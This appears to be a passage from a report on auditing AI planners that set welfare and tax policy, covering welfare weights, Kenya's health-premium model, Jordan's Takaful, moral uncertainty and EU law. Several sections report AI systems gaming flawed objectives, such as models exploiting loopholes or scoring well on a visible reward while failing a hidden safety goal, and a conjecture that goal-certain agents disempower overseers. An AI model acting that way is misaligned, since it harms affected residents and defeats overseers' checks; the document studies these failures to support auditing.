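Equality × output = 2 ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of the smaller holding in every pair)

With four people, the poorest has the smaller holding in three pairs, the second poorest in two, the second richest in one and the richest in none, so their weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. If they hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 coins, the score is 2 + 2.67 + 2 + 0 = 6.67. If the richest person then gains 100 coins, the total rises from 10 to 110 and equality falls from 0.667 to 0.061, but the score stays at 6.67.

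The richest person's wealth adds nothing to the objective unless taxes or trade move some of it to the others, so destroying the 100 extra coins would not lower the planner's score. A council that thought it was balancing equality against output would probably be surprised by this. Some people would defend giving the very rich zero weight, though, and maximin gives zero weight to everyone except the worst off.

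The ordinary Gini coefficient leaves the richest person a small weight, as this table shows:

| Coins held | Weight with the normalised Gini | Weight with the ordinary Gini | Weight with a sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 104 instead of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In a large population the two Gini versions are almost the same. The weight falls steadily from 2 for the poorest person to 1 at the median and nearly 0 at the top. Although this heavily discounts gains to the rich, it gives surprisingly little priority to the destitute, who never count more than twice as much as the median person. Someone at the tenth percentile has a weight of 1.8, so the planner would take $100 from the poorest resident to give that person $112.

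The derivation works only if equality and output are measured from the same holdings. The leaderboard in which language models acted as mayors measured equality in tasks and output in returns on computing cost, so its weights must be calculated separately.

The auditor can find the weights in any formula, even one too complicated for algebra, by adding a dollar to one person's holdings, recalculating the score, and repeating this for everyone else. Dividing each change in the score by the change for the median person gives a list of weights that councillors can read. The auditor should repeat the test with a much more unequal set of incomes, because the weights may change.

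### Weights that the planner can change

Some designers set the weights directly. In the LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues weight each worker's utility, the simulation's measure of welfare, by 1 divided by the worker's pre-tax income. But pre-tax income depends partly on taxes, which the planner sets.

Suppose a worker has a utility of 10 and an income of 100, which adds 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 to the score. A new tax leads the worker to cut their hours, so utility falls to 8 and income to 50. The worker is now worse off but adds 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16 to the score, an increase of 60%. Workers in the simulation may also choose to work zero hours, which makes the formula divide by zero.

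Karten and colleagues report that the distribution of pre-tax incomes stayed stable, so their planner doesn't seem to have exploited this very much. But they also use the score to compare tax schedules, and a higher score doesn't prove that the workers gained.

The AI Economist's second objective has a similar fault that is harder to spot. The main text of the preprint says the weights depend on pre-tax income, while its methods section uses the coins each worker holds, which include the effects of tax. The researchers also scale the weights so that they add up to 1. With one worker the weight is then always 1, and the fault disappears. It comes back with two:

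| | Coins | Utility | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: low-skilled worker | 10 | 4 | 0.91 | |
| Before: high-skilled worker | 100 | 20 | 0.09 | 5.45 |
| After: low-skilled worker | 10 | 3.9 | 0.80 | |
| After: high-skilled worker | 40 | 18 | 0.20 | 6.72 |

Both workers are worse off, but the score rises because the high-skilled worker now holds fewer coins, which gives that worker's high utility a larger share of the weight. The formula allows such a result, but this doesn't show that the trained planner ever produced one.

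Weights that change aren't always a problem. In the power formula, a person's weight falls as their welfare rises, but the score still goes up whenever someone's welfare does. The problem arises when the objective multiplies a person's whole utility by a number that the policy can alter. A designer can use the power formula instead, or calculate the weights once under the existing tax law and keep them fixed while the planner searches. With a fixed weight of 1 ÷ 100, the worker in the first example adds 0.08 after the change instead of 0.16. The designer would have to update the weights between searches, because someone who has become poor would otherwise keep the weight of a richer person.

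A second program can test for this fault by searching for changes that make everyone worse off but raise the score. It should start with invented lists of incomes and utilities, which take seconds to check, and then try the policies the planner can actually choose. If the formula is supposed to measure only welfare, a single such change shows that it is wrong.

A council may also care about something besides welfare, such as libertarian rights, and accept that everyone is worse off for its sake, as Sher allows. It should state any such commitment before the test, because otherwise its staff could later defend any bug by claiming it was a matter of principle.

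### Outcomes that the formula leaves out

If an outcome isn't in the objective, a planner will give up any amount of it for a slightly higher score. An objective of equality times output includes the coins workers earn but not the work it takes to earn them. Under the AI Economist's utility formula, a worker gains about 3.4 points when their coins rise from 100 to 110. If the extra work lowers each worker's utility by 5 points, everyone is 1.6 points worse off, but the planner's score rises by 10%. The simulated workers could refuse work that wasn't worth it, which limited the damage. A government planner that could also cut sick pay would have more ways to make people work.

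Omissions can also affect who is counted. Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps to fund, uses an algorithm with 57 indicators to decide which poor families get cash. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the algorithm counts only Jordanian citizens when it measures household size. Jordanian women can't pass their citizenship to their children on the same terms as men, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and four non-citizen children can count as a household of one.

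Nobody can list every outcome that matters, but a town can leave some out of the objective and use them as a check. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models similarly, giving them a visible reward and separately measuring a hidden safety objective. Leading models scored well on the reward and poorly on the hidden objective, without training on the task.

The town could record hours worked, rent arrears and missed care visits under the current policy and in a trial of the planner's policy. If one of them is much worse in the trial, the council can add it to the objective or limit what the planner may change. If the council adds it, it has to find a new outcome to use as a check. A limit is often simpler, because if the planner can't cut Carl's care visits, the objective doesn't need to include a value for them.

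### Kenya's health premiums

Many governments don't know people's incomes and have to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for income. Kenya's Social Health Authority, which began running the country's public health insurance in October 2024, does this. Households without a salary pay 2.75% of their estimated income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about $2.30) a month. About 83% of the workforce has no reliable income records, so a statistical model uses 43 facts about a household, such as what its roof is made of, to predict how much it consumes.

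Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Behind AI*, investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that rebuilt the model. The authority had disclosed the formula and its variables after a complaint to the ombudsman, but not the variables' weights. Lighthouse Reports estimated the weights from the same 2021 survey of 17,000 households and tested the rebuilt model on households it had set aside.

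| Test of the rebuilt model | Result |
|---|---|
| Variation in consumption that it explains | 66% in towns, 46% in rural areas |
| Poorest households with consumption predicted too high | 80% |
| Poorest households predicted correctly | 16% |
| Households in the poorest 40% that it places above that group | 39% |
| Households in the poorest 25% that it places above that group | More than half |

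The model predicted too little consumption for most of the richest households. This is normal for the method, which pulls predictions towards the middle. The model works with logarithms of consumption, and on that scale it predicts, on average, only a fraction of a household's distance from the middle, roughly equal to the share of variation it explains. When that share is 46%, a rural household that consumes a quarter of the typical amount is predicted to consume about 53% of it, so it pays about 2.1 times what it should. A household that consumes four times the typical amount pays less than half of what it should.

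An elderly farmer and his wife in the survey sometimes skipped meals because they didn't have enough food. Under the rebuilt model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct premium, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio.

The standard way to fit such a model is to minimise the average squared error, which counts an overestimate for a poor household as no worse than an equal underestimate for a rich one. This is a moral weight, even if the statistician thinks of it as a technical default. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told Mukami and colleagues that the government put assessing the wealthy correctly first, even if the poor paid too much. He reasoned that rich people would never report an undercharge, while poor people would have a reason to contest an overcharge. His argument depends on poor people being able to appeal. If the rebuilt model is accurate,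 the system also failed to assess the wealthy correctly.

A designer could instead make an overestimate count three times as much as an equal underestimate. The model would then be trained to predict a figure that a household's true consumption exceeds about three-quarters of the time. Fewer poor households would pay too much, but the premiums would raise less money unless the government increased the rate. Even perfect predictions wouldn't help the very poorest, because the KSh300 minimum is more than 2.75% of any income below about KSh10,900 a month, and 6% of an income of KSh5,000.

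Shortly before the launch, consultants hired by the authority had called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". They proposed changes that, according to Mukami and colleagues, made predictions for those households 7% more accurate. When Lighthouse Reports tried the changes on its own version of the model, the share of low-income households placed in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without access to the real model.

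*SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the authority says its model is equitable and protects low-income households. The real model may differ from the rebuilt one. Lighthouse Reports also didn't compare the model with alternatives, such as the flat KSh500 a month that informal workers could pay under the old system, which took a larger share of income from the poorest members.

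Kenya's government has also used a proxy to judge the whole reform. In November 2026 President William Ruto cited 33.7 million registrations as evidence that more families were protected from medical bills. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) points out that people can be registered without having active cover. The authority's report for the period to March lists 16.81 million principal members, excluding their dependants, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Employers deduct premiums for the roughly 4.2 million salaried members. If nearly all of them were active, only about 0.6 million of the 12.6 million informal members were paying. If an optimiser's objective were to maximise registrations, this result would count as a success.

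### People who adapt to the rule

People change what they report, or what they do, once a rule determines how much money they get. In Jordan, several people told Human Rights Watch that they could submit a Takaful application only if their declared income matched their expenses. Abdelhameed, a father of two who earned 250 dinars a month and spent more, lowered his declared expenses. The agency that runs Takaful says expenses may exceed income by about 20%. He wasn't cheating, but his application now describes a family that breaks even. A system trained on many such applications would underestimate how many poor families live on credit or help from relatives.

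In the AI Economist, simulated workers cut their tax by alternating high and low incomes, but only under schedules with lower rates at the top. The researchers didn't see this under the US federal rates, which rise with income. They measured the gaming by comparing each worker's tax bill with what the worker would have owed on the same total income spread evenly over the years. An auditor can make the same comparison for any schedule before it becomes law.

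In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) search for loopholes more directly. They criticise simulations like the AI Economist for leaving out clever ways of not complying. Their prototype turns a selection of tax laws into formal rules, then tries thousands of ways for a company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. The company's sales in each country stay the same, so its after-tax profits should be about equal under every structure, and large differences suggest a loophole.

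The most profitable structures relied heavily on two Dutch tax provisions used in a well-known scheme, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. The researchers had chosen the laws with this scheme in mind, so the test shows that the method can recover a known loophole but does not yet show that it can find new ones.

A town can apply the same idea to benefits by describing one household in several truthful ways and comparing the results. For example, Carl might pay his carer directly or through an agency. If his benefit changes much between the two descriptions, applicants will soon learn which one to use.

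### AI systems that exploit a flawed score

An AI planner can search for flaws much faster than any applicant. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, explains that an agent can exploit an omission in its instructions just by trying versions until one scores well, without deceiving anyone or trying to evade a check. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects many cases of systems that completed the task as written but not as intended. It recommends testing any new objective repeatedly and remaining distrustful even after extensive experiments.

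Economists recognize a similar problem in employment, where paying staff for what is easy to measure can lead them to neglect their other work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the two problems but notes that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting flawed rewards have been harmless.

A proxy can look reliable until a system maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a reward seems to predict success during training, but optimising it makes success less common. Suppose one past benefit programme enrolled 100 people and helped 60, and another enrolled 200 and helped 120, so enrolment looks like a good proxy for the number of people helped. A system that maximises enrolment then enrols 1,000 people in a programme with a fee that only 50 can afford. Its score is five times the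 previous best, but it helps fewer people than either earlier programme.

The way developers train a model may affect how readily it exploits flaws in its objective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a version with extra reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The test covered only one family of models, which is now old. An auditor should test any model on cases where the score and the council's intention favour different policies, because when they favour the same policy, the auditor can't tell which one the model is pursuing.

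A bad result can occur even when the objective is right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tracing a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction between them. In Kenya, treating overestimates and underestimates equally was a specification problem, the outdated survey was a learning problem, and any false answers on the form were an execution problem. In a simulated town with few possible policies, an engineer can score them all. If the highest-scoring policy is bad, the formula needs to change, even if the planner chose a different policy. If the highest-scoring policy is good but the planner chose a worse one, the engineer should look at the training.

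### Checks before use

The town should finish these checks before the system changes any payment, and someone other than the vendor should run them:

1. Calculate everyone's welfare weight, at current incomes and at much more unequal ones. Stop if any weight differs from what the council approved.
2. Search for changes that hurt everyone and score better. Stop if there is one that the council didn't accept in advance.
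3. Score every policy in a small simulated town. Show councillors the best one without its score, and ask whether they would adopt it.
4. Run a trial with at least three outcomes that the designers left out of the objective and never saw. Investigate any that gets worse.
5. Publish overestimates and underestimates separately for each tenth of the income distribution. An average error can hide a Kenyan pattern. For Takaful, Human Rights Watch asks for the error rates and the weight on each indicator, which Jordan's agency keeps secret.
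6. Describe the same households in different truthful ways, and spread the same income differently over several years. Fix any rule under which the description or the timing changes the payment much.
7. Pay people, and run AI agents, to raise a payment or the planner's score without making anyone better off. Record how many attempts they made, whether they could see the scoring code and what counted as an exploit. Close each loophole and let them try again.
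8. Repeat all of this whenever the model, the data or the law changes, and check after launch whether real households respond as the simulated ones did.

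## Acting under moral disagreement, and who may change the objective

A planner can pass all of those checks and still pursue a formula that many residents reject. The town could build the disagreement into the system, so that it acts when the competing views favor the same action and refers the decision to people when they don't. Eckersley (2019) went further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that no AI system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be fully certain of its objective. He relied on theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

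### A theorem about who exists

The simplest theorem Eckersley uses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It has four conditions:

- **Quality:** some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
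- **Inequality aversion:** if a well-off group lives alongside a large enough badly-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to share one level, even a level only slightly above that of the badly-off group.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that one is better.

No complete and consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Suppose the very happy population has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 90, and a life with a welfare of 3 is barely worth living.

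1. Raise the 1,000 people to 91 and add a crowd of people at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
2. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion makes it at least as good for everyone to have 2.
3. By egalitarian dominance, it is better still for everyone to have 3.
4. The crowd at 3 is therefore better than the original 1,000 people at 90, which contradicts the quality condition.

A utilitarian who adds up welfare avoids the contradiction by giving up the quality condition. With 89,000 extra people and everyone at 3, total welfare is 270,000, against 90,000 for the original population, so the larger population counts as better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, though some philosophers accept it. Accepting it may not be enough, because Arrhenius (2011), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, proved another theorem that replaces the ban on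 the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition. The theorems may also have a weak point, because the appeal of their conditions depends partly on assuming that welfare comes in fine steps, as Thomas (2016) points out in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's impossibility theorems*. Ord's argument about agony and pinpricks relies on the same assumption.

The theorem does not apply to a town that has fixed its list of residents, because nobody is added and dominance addition never comes into play. The quality condition then compares populations of the same size, which egalitarian dominance already covers. A plain sum of welfare and the power formulas both meet the remaining conditions. Eckersley writes that the theorems apply equally to measures governments already use, such as the British health service's quality-adjusted life years. That claim seems too strong for decisions that leave the population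 unchanged.

It is right for decisions about fertility treatment, and perhaps for child benefits, since both can affect how many people are born. The town's monthly grants are difficult because several consistent formulas exist and residents disagree about them.

### How much uncertainty the theorem requires

Where the theorem does apply, Eckersley proposes that the system leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must leave at least two open. If it leaves open only the comparison between the crowd at 3 and the 1,000 at 90, the first three steps still imply that the crowd is better.

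The system could instead assign a probability to each comparison. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. Eckersley suggests that the system take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

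He also prefers uncertain objectives for a safety reason. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one will mostly tolerate them. This is plausible but unproved, and it matters little for a program that only prints a tax schedule. The rule about asking for supervision is useful even for that program, provided somebody answers in time. Grants go out every month, so a system that waits for instructions is in effect choosing to repeat last month's payments.

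### Averaging over theories

The town could instead give each moral theory a credence, meaning the probability that the theory is right, and choose the policy with the highest average score, weighted by credence. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a version of this method, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The method works well if the theories' scores share a common scale, which they usually don't.

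Suppose the council has 75% credence in adding the logarithms of welfare and 25% in adding welfare itself, and is again choosing between policy A (1, 4 and 9 for Carl, Ana and Dev) and policy B (4 each). A leads by 2 points on the sum of welfare, which becomes 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 when weighted by credence. B leads by 0.58 on the sum of natural logarithms, which becomes 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.43, so A wins. If the engineer uses logarithms to base 2, B's lead grows to 0.83, or 0.62 after weighting, and B wins. The base has no moral meaning and never changes how the logarithmic theory ranks policies, but it decides the outcome here. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem with one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils".

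A theory with enormous stakes can also dominate the average even when credence in it is low. Newberry and Ord (2021) call this fanaticism in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If a council has only 1% credence in strict priority for suffering, and the engineer codes that theory as a weight of 600,000 per point, the theory still contributes 6,000 per point to the average and will determine almost every decision.

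One repair is to rescale each theory's scores so that they vary equally across the available options. If only A and B are available, the two theories then have equal gaps, and B wins because the theory that favours it has 75% credence. But the decision can change if someone proposes a third policy that nobody wants, identical to A except that Carl gets 0.1 instead of 1. This policy spreads out the logarithmic scores so much that rescaling leaves only a small gap between A and B on that theory, and A wins instead of B. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories, including this one, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory in play.

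Credences could also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a patient or a hospital's stock of insulin. The benefit of saving the insulin depends on how long a military blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism for that action only. They show that adjusting credences option by option can make a system choose one option over another that every theory ranks higher. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. Such a choice would be very hard to defend in a benefits system. The town would do better to include doubts about a forecast in the forecast itself and use the same credences for every policy.

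It is also unclear whose credences a town should use. A donor can use her own, but Carl has no reason to accept a smaller payment because the mayor is 60% sure of utilitarianism. Szabo and Modgil interpret credences as the share of people who support each theory, which makes the average a kind of vote.

### Bargaining and voting among theories

Newberry and Ord make the comparison with voting explicit by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and trade votes, and then each option gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Delegates for a minority theory always have some chance of winning, so the other delegates have a reason to offer them a compromise. The drawback for a town is that an official would have to tell Carl that his payment had depended on a random draw.

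Ecoffet and Lehman built voting into reinforcement learning and tested it in small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. In one version, each theory gets the same total number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the system scales those votes by credence. Training led to tactical voting, with each theory's votes all going to its favourite option, so a compromise that was every theory's second choice but no theory's favourite could never win. This is bad for a budget process, where people often want the compromise. The other version calculates each theory's votes from its actual preferences and rescales them by variance, which reduces tactical voting but keeps the weaknesses of rescaling.

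When the decision is about money, the town can split it. Suppose it spends half of the $1,200 according to the rule that raises the lowest household income and half according to the rule that raises the lowest income per person after care costs. Ana gets $600 from the first half, and the Bensons get $400 and Carl gets $200 from the second. All three households gain, and nobody has to compare the two theories on a common scale. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report that some large philanthropists already divide their giving in roughly this way.

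They also explain that splitting fails when a choice can't be divided or when the halves cancel out. In their example, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer, so she funds a fertility programme and a contraception programme equally and achieves nothing. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so representatives of the theories would have a reason to fund nets instead if they could bargain. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) formalised this kind of bargaining in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. In the published abstract, they leave open whether it is better than averaging with a suitable common scale.

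### Acting only where the formulas agree

Often the town doesn't need to weigh the theories. Most of the formulas it might consider are anonymous and never fall when someone gains or when a transfer narrows a gap without losing any welfare. A test called generalised Lorenz dominance finds the policies that all such formulas rank the same way. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a teaching module from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out the procedure and the theorem behind it. The town lines people up from worst off to best off under each policy and keeps a running total. If one policy's total is never lower than the other's and is higher at some point, that policy ranks higher by this test.

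Here is the test with a third policy, C, which leaves Carl, Ana and Dev at 3, 3 and 8:

| Policy | Welfare | Worst off | Worst-off two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 3, 3, 8 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

Policy C beats A under every inequality-averse formula, even though Ana falls from 4 to 3. To get from A to C, the town takes one point each from Dev and Ana and gives both to Carl. Each transfer narrows a gap without losing any points. The plain sum is the same for both policies. Ana can still object that she had 4 before, but her objection doesn't affect the result because the test depends only on where people end up. A follower of Nozick would reject the test for that reason.

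The choice between A and B remains undecided. B is better for the worst off and for the worst-off two, but its total is lower. Some reasonable formulas therefore favour A and others favour B, so the system should send the choice to the councillors.

But Policy C makes their choice easier because it eliminates A, leaving them to compare only B and C. Under the power formula, C is better than B whenever α is below about 1.4. The British survey's median and mean estimates of α give different rankings of A and B, but both are low enough to favour C over B. The gambling study's estimates are high enough to favour B. Searching for a policy like C may therefore help a council more than another survey would.

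The system can also use the council's own rulings to settle further cases. Karsu, Morton and Argyris (2017), in *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support*, combine the dominance test with a policymaker's statements that they prefer one distribution to another. If the councillors say they prefer B to C, the system can infer that they should also prefer B to A, since C already beats A.

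The test also shows where a disagreement comes from. If the town measures household income, the test ranks all four of its original divisions of the $1,200, from best to worst: raising the lowest household income first, equal amounts per household, equal amounts per person, and raising the lowest income per person after care costs. If the town measures each person's income after care costs, the test ranks all four in the opposite order. Neither ranking requires choosing α, so Ana, the Bensons and Carl disagree only about what to measure.

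### How often policies stay undecided

There is little evidence on this, and it concerns countries more than tax reforms. Jenkins (2021), in *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, adapted the test to compare inequality in life satisfaction across six countries and found "a substantial number of unanimous rankings". Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti, in *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves*, say that ordinary Lorenz curves cross in most cases, which leaves the comparison undecided. The two findings don't conflict, because ordinary curves compare shares of income and ignore the total, but neither shows how often the test would fail for budgets.

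If the town measures dollars, the test will probably leave many redistributive reforms undecided. A reform that lowers total income can't beat the existing policy, however much it helps the poor, because its last running total is lower. If a reform takes $100 from Dev and gives Carl $75, for example, the test can't rank it against the existing policy.

The town can get more answers by ruling out some formulas. Suppose Carl has $10,000 a year and Dev has $100,000. If the town applies the test to the logarithm of income, the $75 transfer passes easily, because only formulas with an α of at least 1 on income now have to agree. Excluding the other formulas is a substantial moral assumption, and the town should publish it as one.

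Sampling error can also make two running totals appear to cross when they don't. Beach and Davidson (2025) provide statistical tests for this and illustrate them with Canadian census data. A system that skips these tests could send councillors questions that more data would have answered.

### Limits outside the score

Some commitments shouldn't depend on which formula is chosen. If the council guarantees every resident $600 a month after care costs, the system pays Carl $200 and the Bensons $400, then uses its formula to divide the remaining $600. Unlike strict priority for suffering, a guaranteed minimum has a known cost, but it can still be unaffordable. A minimum of $750 would cost $1,350, which exceeds the $1,200 budget, and the system should then report the shortage rather than quietly lower the minimum.

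The town should also protect legal rights with fixed limits, such as a ban on using ethnic origin to set payments. A large penalty in the score for violating them isn't enough, because a big enough gain could outweigh it.

### Who may change what

People will want to change the objective, sometimes for good reasons. An unchangeable formula would preserve its authors' mistakes, but a formula that an official can edit on a Friday afternoon gives residents little protection. The town could divide the power like this:

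| Part of the system | Who may change it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rights and the minimum income | The legislature | Courts can enforce them |
| The welfare measure, the formula and its weights | The council, by recorded vote | Publication and an expiry date |
| Forecasts of how people respond | Statisticians | Publication of the old and new estimates, with their effect on payments |
| Facts about a household | The household and a caseworker | Appeal to someone outside the agency |

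The table does not list the vendor or the AI system among those who may change the objective. A software update that changes anyone's welfare weight changes the objective, so it needs the council's vote, however the vendor describes it.

A legislature could let an agency adjust welfare weights on terms the EU already uses for the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission may amend parts of the Act for five years at a time. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can revoke that power at any point or block a particular amendment, normally within three months. The Commission's power renews automatically unless someone objects, which is less suitable for welfare weights. It would be safer to require a new vote, with the old weights continuing for a short fixed period so that payments don't stop.

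Appeals need two routes. If the agency has missed Carl's care costs, a tribunal can correct his record and his payment. If Carl thinks a weight of 2 should be 3, his complaint should go to the council, because changing the weight would change everyone's payments. Some cases start with the tribunal but end up with the council. When South African applicants failed an income test because of loans in their bank accounts, each could complain about a single mistake, but the pattern showed that the measure itself was wrong. The tribunal should therefore report repeated errors to the council, which should have to reply.

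### What European law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this to include deciding how much a person gets, and list minimum income, housing and disability benefits among those covered. According to the Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, a system can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations to a caseworker, ranks people for home care, or flags applications for a fraud check.

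A planner that sets tax rates for everyone would probably fall outside this category, because it doesn't evaluate any individual's eligibility. The draft also excludes tax remission because it isn't a benefit as such. A government might therefore avoid these rules by giving Carl tax relief instead of an equal grant, which seems hard to justify to him. The interpretation could change, since the Commission's companion draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

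Most of the obligations for this kind of system haven't started, because the July 2026 regulation moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits system that a town launches in early 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for more than three years before the high-risk rules apply to it.

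The Act also lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation (EduVerse, *Remedies and penalties*). According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right is in a chapter that the EU didn't postpone, so it formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether Carl could use it yet.

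Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already limits automated decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A member state can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards, so the article doesn't ban automated benefit decisions. The article may still apply when an official signs off on the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, and a tribunal might reason the same way about a recommended benefit payment.

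None of these rules specifies which welfare formula a government should use. According to the draft guidelines, the safeguards ensure that systems work as intended and are accurate, safe and non-discriminatory. A system that accurately applied a weight of 0.5 to Carl might meet that standard, if the weight didn't amount to unlawful discrimination. Carl would have to persuade the council to change the weight.
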